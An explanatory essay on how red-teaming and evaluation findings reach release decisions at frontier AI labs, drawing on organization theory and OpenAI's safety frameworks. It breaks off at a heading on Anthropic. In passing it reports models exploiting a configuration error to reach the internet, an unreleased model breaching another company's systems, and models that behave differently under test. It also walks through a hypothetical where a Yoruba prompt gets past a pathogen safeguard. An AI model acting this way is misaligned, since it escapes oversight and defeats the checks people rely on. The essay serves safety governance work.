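# How safety findings reach decision makers inside AI labs

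## What has to happen before a safety finding can change a release?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "frontier AI" for systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. That range makes their safety hard to judge, because a model that repairs software for one customer may help another break into it. Developers therefore test their models before and after making them available. Sometimes a test produces a safety finding, which is a result, observation or concern that suggests a model or its safeguards may cause serious harm.

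A safety finding can change a release only if it reaches someone with the authority to approve, delay or stop that release. The people with that authority usually did not run the test and have many other things to weigh. Whether they hear of the finding in time, and in a form they can act on, depends largely on how the company is organized. Organizations in spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation faced the same problem long before AI developers did.

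### What testing produces, and who does it

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model a set of tasks, score the results and compare the scores with those of an earlier model or human experts, or with a threshold the company chose beforehand. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use evaluations to learn whether a model has crossed a capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, has weaknesses that people could exploit, or has undesirable tendencies.

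In red-teaming, which is less orderly, people or other AI systems deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red-teaming yields cases, such as a transcript in which the model gives instructions it should have withheld, rather than the score an evaluation typically yields. Some developers also ask specialists to try a model on realistic work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting experts to run their own biology scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, and to score how much it would help a novice.

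The developer's own staff do much of this work, and contractors and outside organizations do some of it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. Some testers got checkpoints without the usual safety measures so that they could see what the model itself was capable of. However, outside testers mostly work through an external interface, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that this tells them little about the monitoring and working practices around the model. The paper favours "embedded" assessors with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. There are still few examples of this. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organization, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring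 its internal AI agents. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described their access as apparently much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Testers do not always have much standing. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who carry out, manage or study red-teaming of generative AI. In one project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The interviews are good evidence of how a finding can fail to have an effect, but they only weakly indicate how often this happens at a company like OpenAI, because few if any interviewees worked at a frontier developer and more than half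 had under a year's experience.

### The decisions a finding should inform

An early UK government paper on safety processes for frontier AI treated evaluations and red-teaming as aids to decisions about training, securing and deploying models. Company policies have since taken the same approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation during training, before deployment and after deployment among the elements these policies share.

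The earliest of these decisions is whether to continue a training run or a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. That same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, after monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

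The next decision is whether to let the developer's own employees use the model. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them, yet Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is known about how companies make this decision than about public launches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI adopted an evaluation of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) that can block internal use.

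Of all these decisions, public release has the most written guidance. Under risk-management standards, the developer analyses a risk, compares it with criteria set in advance, and releases the product if the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. A company can also give a model to a small group first, restrict who may use it, or withdraw it later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment in turn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move between these stages, and that OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

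Some developers now justify a release with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues are wary of relying on safety cases. Engineers developed them for mature technologies, and an argument about known hazards cannot rule out unknown ones, so a late finding may reveal a hazard that the argument left out.

### Six steps, and how to lose a finding at each

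In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to launch a chatbot in one week. A contract red-teamer who speaks Yoruba finds that the safeguard against questions about dangerous pathogens works in English but fails in Yoruba. Six of her twenty prompts get a full answer.

For the failure to change the launch, someone has to notice it, interpret it and report it. Someone with authority has to receive the report and decide what to do. Then the person who found the problem has to hear the decision, so that she can check it.

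Whether a team notices a safety failure depends on who is testing and what they test. If nobody on the team speaks Yoruba, failures in that language go unnoticed until a user comes across them. Narrow instructions can also cause testers to miss failures. Ren and colleagues interviewed a man whose team at a social media company never discussed anything beyond an assigned list of keywords. Another interviewee had tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A tester who keeps to such a list is unlikely to find a failure that the people who compiled it did not foresee.

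The red-teamer then has to work out what six answers out of twenty mean. The translation may have made the question unclear, or the answers may be too vague to help anybody, which she cannot judge unless she knows biology. If her supervisor files the matter as a translation problem, it goes to the language team, and nobody who works on biological risk sees it.

Even if she reads it correctly, as a contractor she may know nobody at the developer except the project manager who sends her tasks, and launch week is a bad time to bring that manager a problem. An outsourced red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of one exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders, or "blue team", win to avoid a lot of trouble later. She also can't easily go around the company. OpenAI's published sample contract terms require outside assessors to get its written approval before they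 publish their research.

A safety report can't change a release if it lands in a queue the day after the launch meeting, or if it reaches only a manager who has no power to delay anything. It is often hard to tell who does have that power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve AI companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks and found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does assign these roles. An advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make one senior employee formally accountable for responding to embedded assessors' findings, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board or another oversight body.

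Once the report arrives, the decision maker can postpone the launch, launch without Yoruba, add a filter that checks the model's answers, or launch as planned and watch what happens. The decision maker can also put off the question until Tuesday, when the launch goes ahead by default.

The red-teamer still needs to hear what was done about her finding. If engineers have only blocked her twenty prompts, she is the person most likely to discover that a reworded version gets through, but only if somebody tells her there is a fix to test. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organizations track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has not caused new problems. Without this loop, it warns, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". In one documented case, outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone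 can download, and the company recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

Many safety findings can be lost even when each step between noticing a problem and informing a decision maker is fairly reliable. If noticing, interpreting, reporting and receiving a finding each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, about 66% of findings (0.9⁴) reach a decision maker. These figures are invented, and real steps are unlikely to be independent, because a rushed launch makes all of them less reliable at once.

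### Findings that never arrive and findings that leaders overrule

If the chatbot launches on schedule with the gap still open, a user who discovers the gap cannot tell whether the executive in charge saw the red-teamer's report. The finding may never have reached the executive, or the executive may have read it and overruled it.

The harm may be the same whether an executive did not know about a finding or knew and preferred to keep the launch date, but the remedies differ. A better reporting channel helps only in the first case. In the second, it would help more to give somebody else a veto or to require written reasons, though a veto is useless to safety staff who have not heard of the problem.

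In one story from Ren and colleagues' interviews, a boss who wanted the defenders to win discouraged findings before anyone had made them, so fewer could reach anyone higher up. In another, red-teamers broke into weather-forecasting software and paused the sensors connected to its AI. Leaders did know about these attacks, but they were furious and ordered the red-teamers to stop, even though the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

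If a manager summarizes "six of twenty prompts produced full answers" as "minor gaps in multilingual coverage", the executive receives a report but can't weigh the evidence. It makes sense to count this as a finding that never reached the executive. The same applies when a manager reads a full report and withholds it from the executive without the authority to do so.

Overruling a finding can be the right decision. The executive may know of a second filter that catches the Yoruba answers before any user sees them. A good reason like this should still be convincing after the executive writes it down and shows it to the red-teamer, who may know whether the filter works in Yoruba.

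### Why findings about AI models are easy to lose

Test results are often ambiguous. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can shift with small changes in a prompt's wording, and that testers may have less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users, so a low score may understate what the model can do. A capability score also does not directly measure risk, which depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face. Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review covered in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out where each of the company's own methods falls short. These limitations give managers reasonable grounds to doubt an unwelcome result, but they should doubt a reassuring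 one just as much.

The thresholds are also open to argument. In aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but AI companies mostly write their own limits. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of the limits depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development. These scores describe documents as they stood in 2025, and a company may act more strictly than it writes. Still, a red-teamer who got six bad answers out of twenty would find no figure in most of these documents for how many should stop a launch. There is also no agreed rule for combining risks, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

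Models also change while people are testing them. A red-teamer may have found a problem in last week's checkpoint, and engineers may since have trained the model further or replaced the safeguard. They may reply that they have fixed the problem, and they may be right, but only a new test can show it. The standards that Ziosi and colleagues review call for reassessment after every new safeguard, and the launch schedule may not leave time for that.

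Some launches have left little time for testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds, from the same story, that GPT-4 had six months of testing and o3 had days. OpenAI's more recent decisions to hold models back suggest that it does not always put the schedule first. Late testing is also common elsewhere. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began after the software was built, and four described it starting just before release. By that stage a serious finding can mean expensive rework. Fixing the gap in Yoruba would have been an ordinary engineering task three months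 before launch, but in the last week it may mean asking an executive to move the date.

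## Why do organizations lose warnings they already have?

The company has the red-teamer's report as soon as she sends it to her project manager, but the executive may still approve the launch without knowing about it. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) draws a general point from earlier research on attention and search. Information that exists somewhere in an organization may not be available to the people making a decision, or they may be unable to interpret it or spare the effort to use it.

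Jay Galbraith, an American organization theorist, explained how organizations can lose warnings even when everyone is doing their job. In *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems* (1968), a paper for MIT's Boeing Research Project, he started from his contemporaries' finding that no single structure suits every organization, and added that structure still affects performance. His 1974 article *Organization Design* gave the idea its usual name, the information-processing view, which holds that an organization's structure should match the amount of information its tasks require it to handle. Galbraith said his guiding influence was Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human thinking.

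### Limited attention

Simon argued that people in organizations have "bounded rationality", meaning that they try to choose sensibly but have too little attention, memory and time to take in everything relevant or foresee every consequence. They often "satisfice", which means they search only until they find an option that is good enough. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) presents this as his alternative to the decision maker of economic theory, who looks for the best option. An executive satisfices when they approve a launch after reading a two-page summary, because reading every test transcript would take longer than launch week. Zegart points out in *Implementing Change* that bounded rationality affects even intelligence agencies, whose main work is gathering and analyzing information.

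Organizations cope by dividing up the work. Simon illustrated the advantage with a parable about two watchmakers, cited in *Artificial Organisations* (2026). Each makes watches with a thousand parts. The first assembles each watch as a single fragile piece, while the second makes small groups of parts that hold together by themselves. Suppose that with each part there is a 1% chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished piece fall apart. The first watchmaker completes about one attempt in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004). The second, working in groups of ten, completes about nine groups in ten at the first try, and an interruption undoes at most one group.

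Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if most interaction happens within its parts and little happens between them. A company with a language team and a biology team works like this, and each team saves a lot of attention by ignoring the other. The gap in the Yoruba safeguard concerns both teams, but it falls in the area that the division of labour allows each of them to ignore.

People also save attention by passing on conclusions instead of evidence. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon called the resulting loss "uncertainty absorption". The manager absorbs uncertainty by summarizing the red-teamer's results as "minor gaps in multilingual coverage", and the head of testing absorbs more by entering "one open issue, minor" in the launch summary. Both act reasonably, since nobody above them could read everything. Whoever writes the summary also gains influence, because readers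 further up can't easily check it.

### How the chain of command fills up

Galbraith defined task uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. A task requires more information when the organization produces a wider variety of things, divides the work among more specialties, or aims for higher performance. A frontier model launch requires a lot of information for all three reasons. The model has to handle almost any request in many languages, several specialist teams work on it, and the company wants very few dangerous failures.

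A company can't plan all its work in advance because it learns things along the way, and somebody has to decide what to do about them. Managers write rules for situations they can foresee. A rule might require engineers to retrain a filter whenever it misses more than 1% of the English test prompts. Engineers can then act without asking anyone, and teams that never meet can rely on each other to respond the same way.

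A rule about English prompts doesn't settle what to do about prompts in Yoruba. Galbraith called such a case an exception, and the usual practice is to refer it upward until it reaches a manager responsible for all the teams involved. This is efficient if exceptions are rare. Ten teams with a common manager need only ten links, while ten teams that all had to keep in touch with one another would need 45.

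As exceptions become more frequent, managers set goals and leave the methods to the people doing the work. The language team might have to deliver a filter by Thursday that misses no more than 1% of dangerous prompts in any supported language. The team can choose its own training data and tools, and needs to consult its superiors only if it expects to miss the target.

As uncertainty grows, managers eventually face more missed targets and unforeseen cases than they can handle. Reports wait, and managers decide late or with less information than they would like. If the Yoruba report reaches an executive who already has forty urgent messages, it may still be unread when the model launches, even though nobody tried to suppress it.

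### Four ways to relieve it

Galbraith described four strategies for an organization in this position. As *A Summary and Review of Galbraith's Organizational Information Processing Theory* explains, slack and self-contained units reduce the amount of information the organization has to process, while information systems and lateral relations increase the amount it can process. Slack means spare time, staff, money or computing power beyond what the plan needs. A lateral relation is a channel between units that does not pass through their common superior. The examples in the last column of the table are hypothetical.

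| Strategy | How it relieves managers | What it costs | What it could mean in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Fewer problems threaten a target, so fewer need a decision from above | Later launches, idle staff or computing power, or a lower standard | Two free weeks between the last planned test and the launch |
| Self-contained units | A team with all the skills it needs can settle more questions itself | Duplicate specialists, who have fewer close colleagues in their own field | A model team with its own biologist, linguists and safeguard engineers |
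| Vertical information systems | Managers get fuller and more recent data and can revise plans more often | Software, staff to maintain it, and managers' time to read the results | A live list of open findings that the person approving the release has to review |
| Lateral relations | Teams settle a shared problem without waiting for their common superior | Time in meetings, and some loss of control for senior managers | A language specialist who can call the biology team directly, or a joint group that reviews findings |

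Under the model, a company that chooses none of these strategies still gets slack, in the form of lower performance. Unanswered questions don't go away, so either the schedule slips or the product falls short of the company's standard. In an AI lab with a fixed launch date, the schedule can't slip, so the product will probably fall short. Customers notice a late release at once, but they can't tell that nobody read a report, so this shortfall is hard to see from outside.

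Lateral relations range from a phone call between two managers to a permanent team. Galbraith's 1977 book, *Organization design*, also covers integrating roles and matrix designs, in which people report to two managers, such as the head of their specialty and the head of a product. The more elaborate arrangements take more of people's time, so using the most elaborate one everywhere makes little sense.

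Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, generalized this point, arguing that a structure works well when its capacity to process information fits the uncertainty of the work. Too little capacity leaves questions unanswered, and too much wastes time and money on meetings and reports that nobody needs. They offered designers a set of feasible structures to choose from and did not name a best one.

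Different parts of one company may therefore need different structures. Kudesia (2018), drawing on March and Simon, observes that organizations usually leave most of the uncertainty to top managers, who plan, and less to front-line staff, who carry out the plans. This arrangement is awkward for testing AI models, because a junior red-teamer may be the first person anywhere to see a new kind of failure but has less authority to act on it than almost anyone else in the company.

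### When more data does not help

More data could settle some questions about a report that six out of twenty prompts got full answers. The team could try two hundred prompts, or have a second Yoruba speaker check the translations. But more data wouldn't settle a disagreement about what kind of problem it is. The language team may see a gap in translation quality, the biology team may see a route to dangerous knowledge, and the launch manager may see a minor defect in a language that few customers use.

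Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguished these two difficulties. Uncertainty is a lack of answers to questions people know how to ask. Equivocality, a term they took from the psychologist Karl Weick, means there are several conflicting interpretations, so people are not sure what to ask. Managers reduce uncertainty by collecting data, but new data can add to their confusion when a situation is equivocal. They reduce equivocality by talking until they agree on what the problem is.

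Daft and Lengel ranked ways of communicating by "richness", or how much they can change someone's understanding in a given time. Face-to-face conversation ranks highest, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents, and tables of numbers. In conversation, people can notice and correct misunderstandings immediately. Daft and Lengel ranked organizational structures similarly. Group meetings are best for resolving conflicting interpretations, and liaison staff and direct contact also work fairly well. Formal information systems and rules suit large amounts of data whose meaning is already clear.

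For this reason, Daft and Lengel warned that one structure cannot easily replace another. In terms of the table above, a company can't make up for a missing joint review group by buying a better database of findings. The database may deliver "6/20" to the executive within seconds without bringing the biologist and the launch manager any closer to agreement. They expected both difficulties to be common in periods of rapid technological development, in emerging industries and during product launches. A frontier AI developer launching a model is in all three situations, so it probably needs both good data and meetings where people can argue about it.

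*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of how uncertainty about a model's output spreads through the systems around it, found limited guidance on how uncertain validation evidence should affect the conditions for deployment. A decision maker who receives all of a tester's caveats may therefore still have no accepted way to weigh them.

AURA Lab's *media richness theory* reports that later theories qualified the assumption that text is always a poor channel, so Daft and Lengel may have underrated writing. Colleagues who have worked together for years may be able to settle an ambiguous result in a chat thread, but a contractor who has never met the biology team is less likely to manage it.

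### How well the evidence supports the theory

In principle, researchers could test the claim about fit by checking whether organizations do better when their capacity for information matches their tasks. Most of the evidence that Daft and Lengel cite supports a weaker claim. Several studies from 1978 to 1981 found that work units with more varied tasks processed more information. In 1976, Andrew Van de Ven, André Delbecq and Richard Koenig found that departments communicated more when their members depended more on one another. When the work was less routine, people also relied less on impersonal rules and more on personal contact and group meetings. These findings fit the theory, but they mainly indicate that people talk more when their work is hard to plan, and a department that talks more can still make poor decisions.

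*Message Equivocality, Media Selection, and Manager Performance* (Daft, Lengel and Trevino, 1987) came closer to testing performance. Middle and senior managers preferred rich media for ambiguous messages and leaner media for clear ones, and high-performing managers were more sensitive to the difference than low-performing managers. This is encouraging, but it concerns how individuals choose to communicate rather than how a company should arrange its departments. Daft and Lengel acknowledged in 1986 that nobody had tested their proposed link between structures and the two difficulties, and they called their ranking of structures tentative.

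The research methods also had problems. Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, a report for the US Army, complained that most studies of organizational design used small samples and that few followed organizations over time. A study that observes each company only once cannot show whether joint review groups made a company successful or whether successful companies could afford more of them. Huber had a reason to stress these gaps because the report included a proposal for further research. But Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure*, also described much of the field as relatively "soft".

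The idea of slack by default also makes the theory hard to test. If any drop in performance counts as slack, every organization's capacity matches its needs in some way, and no observation could contradict the theory. To test it fairly, researchers would have to measure capacity separately from performance. They would also have to study warnings specifically, which none of the studies above did. For an AI lab, Galbraith's model is more useful for finding where reports may get stuck than for predicting how many a given structure will lose.

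### Warnings that nobody recognizes

In Galbraith's account, people know that they have an exception and send it upward. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied disasters in which people had often not recognized the warning. His 1976 paper, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, examined the public inquiries into three major disasters. In each, events that contradicted accepted beliefs about the hazards had accumulated unnoticed during what he called an incubation period. A trigger, which could be minor, then revealed how weak the defences had become.

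Turner found several reasons why people had missed or misread the warning signs. They held rigid beliefs about what could go wrong, or a more obvious "decoy" problem distracted them. They dismissed complaints from outsiders, struggled with too much information, and played down the danger as it emerged. Suppose the red-teamer's manager firmly believes the safeguard responds to meaning, whatever the language. He will probably blame the translation for the six bad answers. A faster route to the executive won't help, because he sees nothing to report.

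*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, includes his suggestion that people achieve a minimum of coordination by agreeing to neglect the same kinds of consideration. The rules and divisions that make Galbraith's organization efficient also give its members the same blind spots. Outsiders may not share them, so ignoring their complaints is particularly harmful.

Organizations can miss even written warnings. Workers at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand had reported safety concerns in writing before an explosion killed 29 men there in 2010. The company had no procedure for sorting these reports and passing them to a manager who could act. Staff threw many of them away, and the royal commission that investigated the disaster analysed 1,083 of those that remained.

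The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about what better organization could achieve. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of an analysis of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He found that most accidents in risky systems came from one major, preventable failure, but that a substantial minority came from small failures interacting in unexpected ways. He argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. In an AI lab, a safety gap in one language and a monitoring tool that checks only English conversations might each be labeled minor. Two teams could report these faults accurately and on time, and an executive could still miss the danger created by their combination.

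The second edition of Turner's book, which the psychologist Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, noted that Perrow's categories of complexity and coupling had proved difficult to use in analysis and were probably not independent of each other. Perrow pointed out that accident investigations look only at systems that failed, not at similar systems that didn't. This seriously limits Turner's evidence, because inquiry reports can show that warnings came before a disaster, but not how many similar warnings in other organizations were not followed by one.

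Research on high-reliability organizations is biased toward successes. Starting in the 1980s, researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had few serious accidents despite dangerous work. They described people who treated small errors as important news and who, in an emergency, let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide, whatever their rank. An AI lab could copy the second habit by letting a junior biologist stop a test. But the researchers chose organizations with good records, so their work doesn't show how many organizations with the same habits had accidents anyway.

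### The assumption of honest reporting

The main weakness of the information-processing view is that it assumes people pass information on honestly. Galbraith compared how much information people need to handle with how much they can, and left little room for managers who would rather a finding didn't arrive. His predecessors paid more attention to conflict. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, 2019) reports a text analysis that counted the concept "conflict" 160 times in March and Simon's *Organizations*.

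The "team theory" of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, which Malone summarizes, is a mathematical relative of Galbraith's theory that makes explicit the assumption that all members share the same payoff. Each member knows some facts and controls some actions. The designer chooses who tells what to whom, and how each person acts on it, to maximize the team's payoff minus the cost of communicating and deciding. Because the members share that payoff, nobody gains by withholding a fact. In launch week, however, a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date does not share a payoff with a red-teamer who is worried about pathogens, and may soften the red-teamer's report.

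People also collect information for reasons other than making decisions. Eight to Late (2012), a blog about organizations, discusses a paper by Martha Feldman and James March on information as "symbol and signal". A company may commission tests partly to look careful, in which case it will want the tests done but may have little interest in the results.

Power also affects whose warnings count. Turner observed that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognize and which precautions they consider necessary. Tombs (1990) partly attributed the 1988 explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, to "distorted communication". He drew on Bellamy's earlier observation that complex organizations may treat well-informed outsiders as uninformed alarmists. A contract red-teamer who speaks a language nobody else on the project knows could easily get the same treatment. If her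 manager dismisses her report for that reason, a faster reporting system won't help it get any further.

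## How do AI developers route findings to a release decision?

Many developers have published a document that explains, at least in outline, who receives test results and who decides whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve companies had kept a promise, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish such a "frontier safety framework". Six others that made the same promise had not.

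The frameworks are clearest about decisions made by the company's leaders. The contract red-teamer could usually learn from them how the company decides on a launch, but she would find much less about how her report on the Yoruba safeguard reaches the people making that decision.

### OpenAI's two reports and its advisory group

The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers only harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The gap in Yoruba falls within the framework's scope because it concerns dangerous pathogens. A finding that the chatbot insults its users would have to reach decision makers some other way.

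Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated evaluations and collect the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

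A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to safeguards, and gives evidence of how well those safeguards work. The report also estimates the remaining risk and notes any important limitations in the information. The group then recommends release, asks for further tests, or proposes changes such as a stronger filter or a more restricted launch.

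OpenAI's safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's advice or decide without its participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Members who hope for reappointment therefore have some reason to avoid conflict with leadership. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is understandable in a company that releases models often, but it could make the group more reluctant to recommend a delay.

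The two reports should make doubts less likely to get lost before they reach decision makers. A manager who writes "minor gaps in multilingual coverage" in a launch summary may go unchallenged, but the same phrase looks inadequate in a report that has to include evidence of how well the pathogen filter works.

However, the red-teamer's result helps only if the people writing the report know about it. OpenAI's framework does not name the team that compiles either report or set out a procedure for including a contractor's observation. The company promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. Six full answers out of twenty might qualify, but someone at the company would first have to take them seriously.

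Her result might also arrive when nobody is writing a report. Every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through the process, but a chatbot built on an existing model may not need to if an earlier Safeguards Report still covers its risks. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, but someone has to notice the ambiguity first. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. If the earlier report tested the pathogen filter only in English, the company could reuse the filter and the report without anyone checking whether the filter works in Yoruba.

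OpenAI has two provisions that could help with a late or neglected finding. It can ask the group to handle a report urgently when a severe risk develops quickly, which is roughly what the red-teamer needs in launch week. Under the framework, employees, but not contractors, can also request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. An employee who had reported a flaw could check whether the summary includes it.

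### What OpenAI's board sees

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and can review them or require reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

The board's position was stronger in one respect under OpenAI's December 2023 draft. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that the draft created both the Safety Advisory Group and a dedicated Preparedness team. Under the draft, the group's reports went to leadership and the board at the same time. In the 2025 version, recommendations go to leadership, while the board committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for more.

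This change affects who has to act for the board to learn something. Directors who have to ask for reports, rather than receiving every one automatically, need some reason to suspect that there is something to ask about. But a part-time board that received every report could easily become as overloaded as the executive in Galbraith's model. A sensible compromise might be to automatically send directors only the cases in which leadership rejected the group's advice. The 2025 framework doesn't require this, and it sets no deadline for informing the committee before a launch. The power to reverse a decision is less useful if directors learn of the decision after the launch, particularly if the company has published the model's weights and cannot take them back.

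It is also somewhat unclear who does the work at the bottom of this structure. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A reorganization can stop findings from reaching decision makers even if everyone stays, because testers may no longer know whom to tell.

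### OpenAI's additions in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and the new document refers readers to that older framework for details of who decides on a release.

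The new framework applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A finding about a risk too small for the Preparedness Framework may therefore still require a formal assessment.

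Under this framework, OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning might no longer hold. If the company had written that its reasoning depends on the pathogen filter working in every supported language, the red-teamer's six transcripts would contradict a stated assumption, and a manager would find it harder to dismiss them as a translation problem. A vague condition such as "safeguards become less effective" would help her less, because people could still argue about whether six answers are enough.

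For models that fall under EU law, OpenAI must also update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Even without such grounds, it considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, so a finding about a model sold in Europe may concern two boards. The framework doesn't cover what happens if the boards disagree.

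In November, OpenAI described safety reviews between research, staff use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage and that the board committee oversees them. The report leaves unclear how often the group takes part.

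Reviewing a model in stages gives developers more than one chance to act on a finding. Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay records of past work by Codex, the company's coding tool. This review matters because a model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before public release, OpenAI re-examines the alerts that its monitors raised during staff use. A problem that someone dismissed earlier can therefore still affect the launch, as long as the monitors recorded it.

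日本時事新聞 also reports the timing of the finding that led OpenAI to pause training in September. Monitors detected an AI agent's question to an outside chatbot within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. The company has since described a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If most of those hours were spent working out what had happened and whether to stop, this control will not save much time.

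These procedures may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was replacing the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. The two reasons were the breach, in which an unreleased model broke into another company's systems, and that a forthcoming model, Astra, seemed to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating under the existing Preparedness Framework and described the stronger safeguards Astra would need.

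In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, but it announced the rewrite after finding that Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI had to work out part of its procedure for the most dangerous class of model with a particular model waiting. A written route is most useful when people agree on it before an awkward result arrives, because nobody yet knows whose launch it will delay.

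### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

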